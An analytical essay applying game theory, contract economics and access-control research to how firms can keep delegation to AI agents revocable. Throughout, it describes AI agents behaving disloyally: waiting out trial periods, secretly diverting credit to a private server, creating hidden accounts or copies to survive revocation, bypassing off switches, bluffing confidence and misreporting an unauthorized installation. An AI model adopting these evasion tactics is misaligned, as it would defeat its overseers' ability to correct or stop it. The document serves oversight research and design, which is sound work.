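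The owner can offer the trustee future control. Under the arrangement that is best for her, she keeps track of his choices and eventually gives him permanent control if he picks her project often enough. If he doesn't, she permanently takes back all decisions or ends the relationship. She delays these outcomes for as long as she can, because he uses his information for her benefit only until one of them happens.

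Once he has earned permanent control, he picks his own favourite every time, and her payoff drops from 6.4 to 1 per period. She would gain in the short run by choosing the safe project, which gives her 4, but he would then stop cooperating and both would get nothing from the next period on. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping her promise is worth 10 to her and breaking it is worth 4, so she keeps it.

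The firm therefore does worse in the long run even if the employee behaved well from the start. Li and colleagues compare this with Apple in the 1990s. The freedom that had attracted creative engineers later made it hard for managers to cut costs, because the engineers refused to change how they worked. The published version, *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017), concludes that power can become entrenched even when the owner uses power as well as possible, and that an established firm may ignore a new opportunity that everyone can see.

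Nobody removes this employee or Svolik's established dictator, so an outsider might not be able to tell them apart. But the dictator's allies lost their power to someone they could not watch or stop, while the owner gave hers up knowingly, in return for years of good decisions. Her situation is also recoverable because she can still end the relationship, though she would lose more than she gained by doing so.

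The result depends on both the hidden projects and the lack of payment. Li and colleagues show in the draft that if the owner could see which projects were available, or could freely pay a bonus, a patient owner and employee could cooperate for ever without a permanent transfer of control. An owner may therefore be able to avoid entrenchment by keeping better records.

### From dictators to software

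Poor observation is the parallel that carries over most directly to AI agents. The dictator's allies miss half of what he does, and OpenAI took a week to connect its own agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. A firm also faces the rising standard of proof in the first table. If it demands the same certainty before every suspension, it will probably act too late, because acting on suspicion is most useful while revocation still works well. A firm can often justify acting on less evidence than a coalition can, since an unnecessary suspension may lose it only an afternoon's work.

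For the same reason, the firm may never reach the point at which the coalition gave up. The coalition gave up there because failed plotters lose everything. If they kept the 3 they would have had under an established dictator, a coup with a 20 per cent chance of success would be worth 4.4, so they would still try. A firm that loses nothing by a failed attempt can keep trying while it has any chance of success. It has to worry more about r falling to zero, or about an agent that could punish an attempt, for example by deleting the firm's records.

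Firms can also suffer from free riding when the power to stop an agent is divided among the department that uses it, the security team, the cloud provider and the company that trained the model. Each has a reason to wait for another to accept the disruption and the blame. In the coup example, two people with 40 points each acted when ten with 8 points each did not. A firm would do better to give one named person the means and the duty to stop the agent than to divide them among ten people.

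A dictator ages and eventually dies, so allies who dare not remove him can wait. Even established rule is therefore not strictly an absorbing state for the coalition. A company may withdraw an old AI model, but copies that the agent has placed elsewhere would not wear out as a dictator does.

Every dictator also rules through other people, such as generals, who could betray him or become rivals, so he has his own guardianship dilemma. An agent that can run copies of itself needs fewer helpers, and copies with the same goals have less reason to turn on each other than the men around Stalin did. But the copies may not always agree. At least one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack refused to take part.

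A dictator's rise also tends to take years, because he has to replace commanders one at a time, and each replacement gives his allies a chance to notice. In the first example, three attempts gave the coalition three chances to respond and ended his rule about two times in three. If he had taken all three steps before anyone looked, the coalition would have had only a 20 per cent chance of removing him and would not have tried. The laboratory's research agent installed more than a hundred components in twelve minutes. Under a monthly review, an agent could therefore go from contested to established between two meetings, even if each step was as small as a dictator's.

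## Can a good record or future rewards keep a trustee loyal?

Employers decide whom to trust with more by looking at how people have behaved with less, and they keep people honest partly by offering future rewards. Both methods can work well when the trustee's options are fixed. If the trustee can enlarge its options, it may be behaving well only because it is waiting. For example, an agent that becomes established between two monthly reviews may have passed every earlier review. Future rewards must also outweigh a temptation that grows with the trustee's options.

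### Starting small

A cautious delegator begins with small tasks and hands over larger ones later. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long-term partnership in which neither partner knows whether the other is good or bad. They choose the stakes together, and each then decides whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria described in *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002), the partners generally begin with low stakes and raise them over time, and the good and bad types separate quickly. Two good partners can end up cooperating no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

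A one-sided example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose a disloyal trustee gains nothing from honest work and can abuse trust only once, for a gain proportional to the stakes, before the delegator stops trusting it. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains by waiting a period only if the stakes are about to rise by more than one ninth. If the delegator raises them by exactly one ninth each period, the trustee gains nothing by waiting and may as well abuse trust at once, when the stakes are still small.

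Suppose that at full stakes the delegator gains 1 per period if the trustee honours its trust and loses 5 if the trustee abuses it. If the stakes take n periods to reach that level, a loyal trustee is worth (n + 10) times the starting stakes, and the delegator loses 5 times the starting stakes to a disloyal one. A delegator that believes the trustee is loyal with probability p should therefore begin if p(n + 10) ≥ 5(1 − p).

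| Believed chance of loyalty | Highest starting stakes | Periods until full stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 100% | 0 |
| 20% | 35% | 10 |
| 10% | 2.5% | 35 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 85 |

Even a very suspicious delegator can begin delegating, as in Watson's result, but it may have to wait a long time before the trustee is of much use.

The delegator also has to avoid raising the stakes too quickly. After one clean period in this example, it would be sure that the trustee was loyal and would want to go straight to full stakes. A disloyal trustee that expected this would behave well for one period first. Watson's earlier paper requires the partners' plan to survive renegotiation. The partners still start small under that condition, but the quick separation of good and bad partners does not carry over.

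### When disloyal trustees wait

Starting small works in the example because the delegator controls how fast the temptation grows. The delegator loses this control if the trustee can enlarge its own options. When r falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in the earlier worked example, the value of abuse rises from 4.8 to 10.2. A trustee that gained nothing from honest work would wait up to seven periods for that increase. Smaller first tasks would make it more willing to wait, because they reduce what it could take now but not what it could take later.

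Bayes' rule gives the amount that a delegator can learn from a trial. Let p be the chance of loyalty beforehand, and a the chance that a disloyal trustee abuses trust during the trial. If nothing goes wrong, the chance of loyalty becomes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

If every disloyal trustee reveals itself during the trial, a is 1 and a clean trial proves loyalty, but if they all wait for wider options, a is 0 and p′ equals p, however long the trial lasts.

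Suppose half the trustees are loyal. Some of the disloyal ones wait, and each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of abusing trust on each task. The table gives the chance that a trustee with a clean record is loyal.

| Tasks without abuse | No disloyal trustee waits | Half of them wait | All of them wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 67% | 50% |
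| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67% | 50% |

When half of the disloyal trustees wait, the first 50 tasks remove almost all of the impulsive ones, and the next 950 remove practically no more. With the payoffs used earlier, a 67 per cent chance of loyalty justifies delegation if r is at least 0.44, but delegation that the delegator can never revoke requires a 76 per cent chance.

Testing more trustees doesn't reveal how many are waiting to abuse trust later. If a firm tests 100 trustees and 25 of them abuse its trust, the other 75 may all be loyal, or 25 of them may be waiting. The firm would see the same results in both cases. Copies of one AI model make the problem worse because they may all share the same disposition. A thousand clean records from a thousand copies could then be closer to one trustee's long record than to evidence about a thousand trustees. If the supplier replaces the model, the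 firm may have to start testing again.

A trial can still catch careless or impulsive agents. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents broke rules mainly when the permitted route was blocked, so a firm could learn a good deal by including obstacles such as rejected invoices and broken tools in its trial. The experiments gave little sign that agents were waiting for a better opportunity, but an agent that was waiting would have behaved well in them.

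### Failures that look like bad luck

Watson's partners know when they have been betrayed, whereas a user of an AI agent may be unable to tell deception from an honest failure. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this problem. For each task, a user can do the work herself, at some cost, or pay an agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. The user does not know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or strategic. A strategic agent wants only the fee, which it receives even if it fails.

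Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either period of a two-period game. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

A better reputation lets the agent bluff more. Suppose a user delegates only after a confident report. If her trust would survive a failure, a strategic agent bluffs by claiming high confidence on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, the agent has to weigh the present fee against the next one. Let the present fee have weight w and the next one 1 − w, and suppose that hard tasks succeed 15 per cent of the time. A bluff earns the present fee but loses the next one with probability 0.85, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if w is greater than 0.85(1 − w), that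 is, above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only sometimes, but more often as the user becomes more confident of its honesty and ability.

The user also sees an agent's performance only if she delegates to it. An agent can keep a likely failure off its record by reporting low confidence so that she rejects it. It may even hide its confidence on easy tasks, but the proofs show that this can happen only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest.

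Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task. It still reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. Where theory predicts that a strategic agent always bluffs, the model bluffed about 72 per cent of the time, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

With real mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points when the researchers asked it directly and by 19.2 points in the game. Of the answers to which it gave at least 90 per cent confidence, 87 per cent were correct outside the game and 74 per cent were correct in it.

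A user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. Most of that loss, 71 per cent, would remain even if she knew exactly how the model distorted its reports, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. These figures come from one model and a simulated user who reasons perfectly, so they may not describe real users well.

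The agent in this game can misreport its confidence but cannot gain new options. The problem with bad luck also applies to agents that can gain them. When the university laboratory's agent installed software without permission, it first described this as an installation that had failed because a component was missing. A delegator with a high opinion of the agent would have had little reason to doubt that account.

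### Postponing the reward

A delegator that can't identify disloyal trustees can try to make honouring trust worthwhile for them too. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, examine a company (the delegator) that invests in a foreign country, with the host government as trustee. In each period the company invests, and the government then either keeps an agreed share of the output or seizes all of it. No court can prevent a seizure, but after one the company never invests there again. For actual cases, they cite a count of at least 1,535 firms that had to give up investments in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976.

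If the government receives the same reward in every period, the company may have to keep its investment low so that the government is not too tempted to seize the output. Thomas and Worrall show that the company does better to pay the government nothing at first and more later. As the payments come closer, the government has more to lose by seizing the output, so the company can safely invest more.

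In the following invented example, the discount factor is 0.6 and an investment of I produces output of 2√I.

| | Same reward every period | Postponed reward, first period | Postponed reward, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Output | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Government receives | 0.48 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Company's profit | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.2 |

Both plans are worth 1.2 to the government, but postponing the reward raises the plan's value to the company from 0.9 to 1.14. From the second period on, the government could seize 2 instead of 1.2. It stays loyal because it then receives 0.8 in every period, which is also worth 2 in total.

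Companies have used similar methods. Thomas and Worrall mention a Canadian oil-sands project that Imperial Oil cancelled in 1981 and later resumed in six stages. One executive said the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there". Thomas and Worrall also note that there were no major expropriations after 1978. That is weak evidence for the theory, since politics may have become more stable and low commodity prices may have made seizure less attractive.

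Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proves a more general result that also covers loans and employment. When one side can break the current agreement and is impatient enough for the temptation to matter, every efficient arrangement that it has no reason to break eventually becomes the one that is best for that side, even if the other side had all the bargaining power at the start. In one of Ray's examples, an employee at first works longer and longer hours for pay that only just makes up for the effort, but eventually receives the whole value of the work. The employer then gains nothing more, much like the owner who kept her promise of permanent control.

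#### How much would a loyal trustee need?

When the loyalty condition fails by a small amount, a small postponed reward can restore it. In the known decline described earlier, trust unravelled because abuse was worth 0.2 more than honouring trust in the fourth period. A bonus of 0.02 per period from then on, received only while the trustee honoured trust, would have made up the difference.

A steeper fall in r requires a larger bonus:

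| r falls to | Value of abuse | Bonus needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 15.6 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 21 | 1.1 |

The delegator gains only 1 per period from honest work. If r falls to zero, the necessary bonus is more than the whole arrangement is worth to the delegator.

The form of the reward also matters. Ray assumes that a larger reward raises the value of breaking the agreement by no more than it raises the value of keeping it. A reward such as an administrator's login might violate this assumption, because it could help the agent escape. Even a harmless reward loses some of its effect if the agent can keep it after escaping. With r at 0.5, a bonus of 0.2 is enough if an escape would end the payments, but the delegator has to offer 0.36 if they would continue.

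The trustee must also believe that the reward will come. When it is due, the delegator may prefer to start again with a new trustee that is still working for little. Ray notes that if the delegator can do this without loss, no efficient arrangement includes postponed rewards. They become possible again if later trustees can see how the delegator treated earlier ones, or if the delegator loses something by replacing a trustee. A firm that can quickly exchange one AI model for another is well protected against a bad agent, but its promises are hard to believe because replacement is so easy. A promise would also have no effect on an agent that cares only about its current task.

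### When the trustee can do without the delegator

The threat to end a relationship can keep a trustee loyal only if the trustee would be worse off without the relationship. Some economists used such a threat to explain why developing countries repay foreign loans, since a country that defaulted might never be able to borrow again. *Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1988) argues that this threat cannot support lending on its own, because a country that defaults can still save.

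Suppose a country borrows 100 in every bad year and repays 110 in the good year that follows. In one good year, it defaults, puts 91 of the 110 into a foreign bank account that also pays 10 per cent interest, and keeps the other 19. In the next bad year, it withdraws 100, the amount it would have borrowed. In the next good year, it has no loan to repay, so it refills the account and keeps 19 again. The country is no worse off in bad years and better off in good ones. Lenders can foresee this, so they never make the first loan.

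Real harvests and prices are less predictable, so Bulow and Rogoff let the country buy insurance abroad and pay for it in advance. In their argument, the country defaults when its debt reaches its highest ratio to the value of its future income. From then on, the money it would have spent on repayments is more than enough to buy equally good insurance. The proof requires only that the country prefers more to less and can hold assets abroad that its former lenders cannot seize. If lenders can also punish a default directly, for example by obstructing the country's trade, they can lend up to the value of that punishment, but a good record of repayment does not raise this limit.

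Thomas and Worrall acknowledge that Bulow and Rogoff's criticism would apply to their model if it described ordinary debt. But the company in their model supplies technology and expertise that the host country cannot get elsewhere, so the country's savings would not replace them.

An AI agent that builds up resources outside the relationship may become like the country with a foreign bank account. Suppose the invoicing agent diverts a little computing credit each month until it can pay for its own server. The server is of little use to it while it works for the firm, but if the firm shuts it out, a copy of the agent can run there.

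In the earlier worked example, a trustee that was sure to escape would still honour trust if escape brought it no more than 7/9 per period. The same limit applies to what a trustee can earn elsewhere after a successful revocation. An agent that could replace about four fifths of what it gets from the firm would therefore be disloyal even if r were 1. The server has this effect only because it replaces something the firm provides. If the agent would enjoy the server equally with or without its position, owning the server would not affect its loyalty.

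The firm might notice nothing wrong while the agent saved, because the invoices would be correct and the off switch would work when tested. To restore the threat, the firm would have to find the server and be able to take it away, or supply something the agent could not buy with its savings.

### Should AI systems have property and contracts?

Owning property can also give a trustee a reason to stay loyal if a court can take the property away. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting future AI systems of roughly human ability own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them, as companies already can. The proposal's purpose is to make conflict between AI systems and people less likely, so it doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious.

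Under present law, an AI system is its maker's property. If the system's goals differ from its owner's, the owner can gain by shutting it down or retraining it, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model people and AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Shutdown, retraining and total control all count as attacks by people. An attack by AI is any strategy that could stop people from pursuing their own goals. Each side wants the effects of its attack to be permanent, because an opponent that recovered could strike back.

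| AI | People | AI receives | People receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks | Leave AI alone | 5,000 | 0 |
| Leaves people alone | Attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Leaves people alone | Leave AI alone | 3,000 | 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Legal penalties would hardly help, because the AI already expects to lose everything. Thomas and Worrall describe a government in a similar position. In 1963, the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka for nationalising American oil companies' facilities. With no more aid to lose, Sri Lanka nationalised almost all the remaining foreign petroleum marketing facilities.

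#### Why protection from shutdown is not enough

A simpler proposal would give AI systems a right not to be deleted or needlessly reprogrammed, but people could still make them work for human purposes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that, with this right in place, the payoffs are 1,500 for an obedient AI and 3,500 for people. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would give it 1,000, and people do better by using its labour than by leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

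But this peace depends on the exact payoffs. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to stop it from attacking. That would leave them at most 2,999, so they would rather leave the AI alone. The AI would then do better to attack.

The AI also has little reason to believe that the right will last. People give something up whenever they improve its treatment, so they would gain by withdrawing the right later. If they expect AI to become more powerful, they also have a reason to act early, as a side usually does when it expects its relative power to decline.

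#### How trade changes the payoffs

Contracts can make both sides better off. Salib and Goldstein give the example of people who provide an AI with computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. They argue that many ordinary bargains like this would make peace more valuable than conflict. They don't expect people and AI to sign a contract not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to enforce it. The AI would also need property rights, because it could not otherwise keep what it earned.

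To extend their table with an invented figure, suppose trade is worth 250 a year to each side for as long as peace lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 2,500 to the value of peace. Peace is then worth 5,500 to each side and a successful surprise attack 5,000, so neither wants to attack a peaceful opponent. But each would still attack if it expected the other to, because 1,000 is better than nothing, so trade on this scale makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

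Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to trade even if AI systems became better at every valuable task. A system whose time was worth more in medical research could gain by paying someone to do its paperwork, even if it could do the paperwork faster itself. This explains why AI might hire people rather than do everything itself, but it leaves open whether AI would rather hire people than take what they own.

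#### Do rights make the trustee too powerful?

An AI that can own property and make contracts can use those rights to gain power. It could legally buy computers, hire people and pay for its own security. Salib and Goldstein reply that wherever the rights have any effect, the incentive for peace is strong enough that they do more good than harm on average. They add that an AI with something to lose can be fined, so rights would also make it possible to enforce duties, including limits on how much power it may acquire. They acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

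In the extended example, rights help only if they raise the value of trade more than the value of an attack. If the AI used its property to increase its payoff from a surprise attack to 6,000, trade worth 2,500 would no longer be enough to deter it. Bulow and Rogoff's argument suggests that a fine deters an AI only if a court can reach its property, and that the loss of trade deters it only while it needs what people sell. Lawfully owned resources might be easier to trace than secret savings, but the AI could also spend its income on becoming independent.

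Salib and Goldstein make their proposal for systems that people can no longer reliably control but that could not be sure of defeating people either. They regard current systems as too weak for such a conflict because their owners can turn them off. A firm that can still close its agent's account has more control than the proposal assumes, and would itself lower r if it gave the agent legal ownership of the server it ran on.

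## How can delegation be kept revocable, and what does that cost?

A firm can preserve its ability to close its agent's account by slowing the growth of the agent's options, making sure it notices that growth, or making revocation more reliable. Each measure reduces the benefit of delegation, so the firm also needs to know how much the power to revoke is worth.

### Permissions for one task at a time

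Companies usually give employees every permission their job might require, because nobody has time to change the permissions for each task. Many companies treat AI agents the same way. But an agent receives its task as text, so a program can read it and grant only the permissions the task needs. Noyan (2026) tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 tasks invented for six departments of a fictional company. Each task came with a list of the permissions it required, chosen from a set of 15 that included reading the database and sending email outside the firm. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict these lists and tested it on the other 100.

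Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9 per cent of this exposure, and adding the model raised this to 84.4 per cent. Only about 0.5 of the remaining 4.8 or so per task came from permissions the task did not need, so a better model could not have safely removed much more.

However, 23 per cent of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should keep this figure below 10 per cent and grant permissions with a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model from Anthropic, left out at least one needed permission in 11 per cent of tasks, compared with 21 per cent for the small model on its own. But it granted unneeded permissions in 42 per cent of tasks, compared with 23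 per cent for the small model.

A missing permission can also give the agent a reason to break the rules. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route raised the rate of forbidden shortcuts from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. If those rates applied to Noyan's tasks, blocking 23 per cent of them would raise the overall rate to about 5.5 per cent. The two tests are very different, so this figure is only a rough guide. Still, a firm that withholds permissions should probably give its agent a quick way to ask for more.

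Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and sending requests to outside websites. These rules added nothing while the model was working. Without the model, they reduced the exposure of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of their legitimate tasks. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks needed both permissions in the pair. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after an agent has used the first, but has not tested this.

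All 600 tasks in the evaluation were honest, so it doesn't show how often someone could get the model to grant too much by altering a task's description. Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however clever it is, but the agent may find a different credential in an old message. Withholding permissions is still useful because no general test can predict how rights will spread, and a right the agent never receives cannot combine with others.

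### Which permissions need the most care?

Checking every permission for every task would take too much effort. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind suggest varying the checks with the stakes. An agent could have standing permissions for routine work whose effects are easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If an agent failed at a reversible task, the system could automatically reassign the task. If it failed at an important irreversible one, the system would stop the work or call a person. The paper offers this as a framework and does not report a test of it.

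They define reversibility as whether someone can undo a task's effects, and their examples of irreversible tasks include sending an external email and deleting a database. A firm can still revoke an agent's delegation after either. Registering a new account is easy to undo if the firm knows about it, but the new account may let the agent keep access after the firm closes the original one. A firm that sorted permissions only by whether it could undo their effects might therefore treat account registration as routine. It should also ask whether a permission would make the agent harder to remove.

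Tomašev and colleagues would give agents with a good reputation more freedom and less supervision. They acknowledge that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. A trustee that was waiting for wider options would also have a good record and gain the most from the extra freedom. A good reputation therefore justifies giving an agent harder work more than it justifies giving it permissions that affect revocation.

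### Noticing new options

A firm can check the agent's results or follow its work as it happens. Checking results takes less effort and will find a wrong invoice, but an agent with a hidden account may still produce correct invoices. To notice that the agent has gained new options, the firm has to follow its work. The firm's own system records are better evidence than the agent's reports, as the incident at the university laboratory showed.

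Monitoring becomes harder when agents delegate to other agents. If the firm's agent hires a second agent, the firm may have no right to inspect the second agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the first agent monitor the second and send the firm a signed report. The signature proves who wrote the report, but the report may still be wrong, so they also propose that an outside body certify the first agent's monitoring.

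Noyan's system can also record a forbidden use of a permission without blocking it. No task fails as a result, but the firm learns of the use only afterwards. Recording alone may be enough for a permission to read files. It is less suitable for permissions that affect revocation, because in the earlier worked example even certain detection failed to deter a trustee that had already cut r below one half.

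The value of r depends on both noticing an abuse and being able to stop it. If the firm notices 70 per cent of abuses and can stop the agent in 70 per cent of those cases, r is 0.49, which is below the 0.61 needed for loyalty in the worked example. Either perfect monitoring or a perfect off switch would raise r to 0.7, but raising it further would require improving both.

### Letting access run out

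An agent with an expiring grant loses access unless someone renews it, whereas an ordinary grant lasts until someone takes it away. In *A Temporal Access Control Mechanism for Database Systems*, Bertino, Bettini and colleagues (1996) describe a system that gives each authorisation a period of validity and revokes it when that period ends.

An expiry date on access can keep a trustee loyal even if the firm has no other way to revoke that access. In the worked example, honouring trust is worth 10 to the trustee. Abuse is worth 21 if the trustee is sure to escape, because it receives 2 in every later period. If its access ran out four periods after the abuse, abuse would be worth about 9.2, so the trustee would stay loyal. If the access lasted five periods, abuse would be worth about 10.4 and the trustee would be disloyal.

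Setting an expiry date on the agent's access protects the firm only if the agent can't renew that access itself and the firm notices any abuse before renewing it. The protection is weak if whoever handles renewals approves almost every request, as users of one coding agent reportedly did. Expiry also has no effect on copied data or on an account that the agent has created without an end date.

### Revoking rights that the agent has passed on

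An agent may pass its rights on to others before the firm revokes them. For databases, *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) defines revoking a grant as returning the system to the state it would be in if nobody had ever made that grant.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday | The firm lets the agent read customer records and pass that right on |
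| Tuesday | The agent passes the right to a helper |
| Wednesday | The helper passes it back to the agent |
| Thursday | The firm revokes Monday's grant |

Suppose an agent receives a right on Monday, grants it to a helper on Tuesday, and is granted the same right by the helper on Wednesday. If Monday's grant is revoked, both should lose the right, because without that grant the agent would have had nothing to pass on. A simple system might check whether the agent had another source for the right, find Wednesday's grant, and leave both with access. Griffiths and Wade avoid this by comparing times. The agent could not have passed on a right on Tuesday that it only received on Wednesday, so the helper loses its right, and the helper's grant to the agent then fails as well.

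If the finance department had also given the agent the right on Monday, both the agent and the helper would keep it. The firm might not expect this, because the person who revokes a grant may be unable to see the agent's other grants. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant. When the firm revokes a labelled grant, the helper loses whatever the agent passed on under that label, even if the agent still has the same right from finance.

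Their method can also remove rights that should remain. Suppose the finance department gave the agent the right on Wednesday, and the agent then passed it to the helper a second time. The system keeps only the earlier of the agent's two identical grants to the helper. When the firm revokes Monday's grant, the helper therefore loses the right, although the second grant was valid. A later correction records both grants.

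Removing every right that an agent passed on can interrupt other people's work. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a form of revocation that leaves those rights in place. This would suit a manager who changes jobs, because her former staff still need their access. If an agent is under suspicion, it is safer to remove the rights it passed on as well.

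In Griffiths and Wade's system, revocation takes effect only after the user's current transaction ends, because checking permissions before every action would slow the database down. That delay hardly matters if a transaction lasts a second, but an AI agent whose permissions were checked only at the start of a long session could do a great deal before losing them. Griffiths and Wade also assume that nobody has stolen another user's login and that authorised users do not copy data for others, but an agent trying to keep its access might do both.

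Tomašev and colleagues propose automating this kind of revocation. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel the access tokens of that agent and every agent further down the chain. This could stop an abuse within seconds, but a false alarm would stop the whole chain just as quickly. They also suggest naming a backup agent in advance, which would make both justified and mistaken revocations less disruptive.

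### Will the trustee leave the switch alone?

A well-meaning trustee may still interfere with revocation if it is confident that it knows what the delegator wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants whatever a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. Suppose it believes the plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, but letting her decide is worth 8 because she will stop a bad plan, so the robot leaves the switch alone. If it believes the chance of a bad plan is only 1 per cent, letting her decide adds just 0.2. If it also expects her to stop one good plan in twenty by mistake, letting her decide is worse on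 average than acting at once, so it bypasses the switch.

The robot in this game has no goals of its own, so the result does not cover a trustee that gains from abusing trust. The result does mean that a loyal trustee could become harder to stop as it learned more about its work. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop, whose value to the agent should not depend on its current task. The agent would then have no more reason to resist shutdown during an important job than during a trivial one.

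### What agency law adds

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Under both American and English law, the principal can normally withdraw the agent's authority at any time, but she may have to pay damages if doing so breaks a contract.

Authority given as security is an exception. A power of attorney is a document that authorises one person to act for another. Under the British *Powers of Attorney Act 1971*, the giver cannot revoke it without the holder's consent if it is stated to be irrevocable and secures either the holder's interest in property or an obligation owed to the holder. *SDLTM31915*, a page of guidance from the British tax authority, gives sample wording that names the agreement behind the obligation. A lender might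 hold such a power to sell a borrower's house. If the borrower could revoke it, he would probably do so just when the lender needed it. He can revoke it once he has repaid the loan.

An AI agent cannot currently hold such a power because it cannot own property or be owed anything, but the company that supplies it can. A firm should therefore check whether its contract with the supplier gives away any authority the firm expects to be able to withdraw.

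Withdrawing authority may also fail to protect the firm if outsiders don't know about it. Under English law, someone who deals with the holder of a power of attorney without knowing it has been revoked can treat the deal as valid. American law has a similar rule for outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent still has authority. Courts may not treat software in the same way, but a firm that has let its agent place orders for years should not assume that closing the account cancels orders the agent sends later. It should tell its bank and suppliers immediately, or arrange in advance for them to check whether the agent still has authority.

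### What is the power to revoke worth?

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a choice between developing a piece of wild land and preserving it for now. If people later learn that the land is worth more in its natural state, they can act on that knowledge only if they haven't built on it. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

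A delegator who can revoke has the same advantage. Suppose the trustee in the worked example has an 80 per cent chance of being loyal and, if disloyal, abuses trust at once. When r is 1, so that revocation is certain, delegation is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 to the delegator. When r is 0.5, the expected loss from a disloyal trustee rises from 5 to 18.5, and delegation is worth only 4.3. Raising r from 0.5 to 1 is therefore worth 2.7 to the delegator.

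The last column of the table shows how much of an honest trustee's output the delegator could give up to raise r from 0.5 to 1 without being worse off.

| Chance that the trustee is loyal | Value of delegating when r is 1 | Value when r is 0.5 | Value of certain revocation | Output worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.7 | 9.43 | 0.27 | 3% |
| 90% | 8.5 | 7.15 | 1.35 | 15% |
| 80% | 7 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 34% |
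| 70% | 5.5 | 1.45 | 4.05 | 58% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0 (does not delegate) | 2.5 | 50% |
| 30% | 0 (does not delegate) | 0 (does not delegate) | 0 | none |

The power to revoke is worth most when the delegator has serious doubts but would still delegate. A delegator that is almost certain of the trustee's loyalty gains little from it, and one that expects disloyalty will not delegate even with the power to revoke.

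These figures leave out deterrence, because this disloyal trustee abuses trust whatever r is. A purely self-interested trustee would honour trust once r reached 0.61. If the doubtful 20 per cent were trustees of this kind, certain revocation would be worth 5.7 instead of 2.7. But the power to revoke is worth much less if r will fall before the delegator learns anything, as it might with a trustee that waits.

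### What the delegator gives up

The most obvious drawback of keeping delegation revocable is unfinished work. In Noyan's test, 23 per cent of tasks lacked a permission. A measure that stopped that share of tasks would be worthwhile in the 80 per cent row of the table but not in the 90 per cent row, assuming that it raised r from 0.5 to 1 and that nobody restarted the stopped tasks. The loss would be much smaller if a person could approve a missing permission within minutes, although someone would have to pay for that person's time.

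A more cautious agent may also be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who can make a robot less sure of what its user wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Further uncertainty made it more willing to wait for the user but worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so such caution may reduce usefulness most in agents with the widest options.

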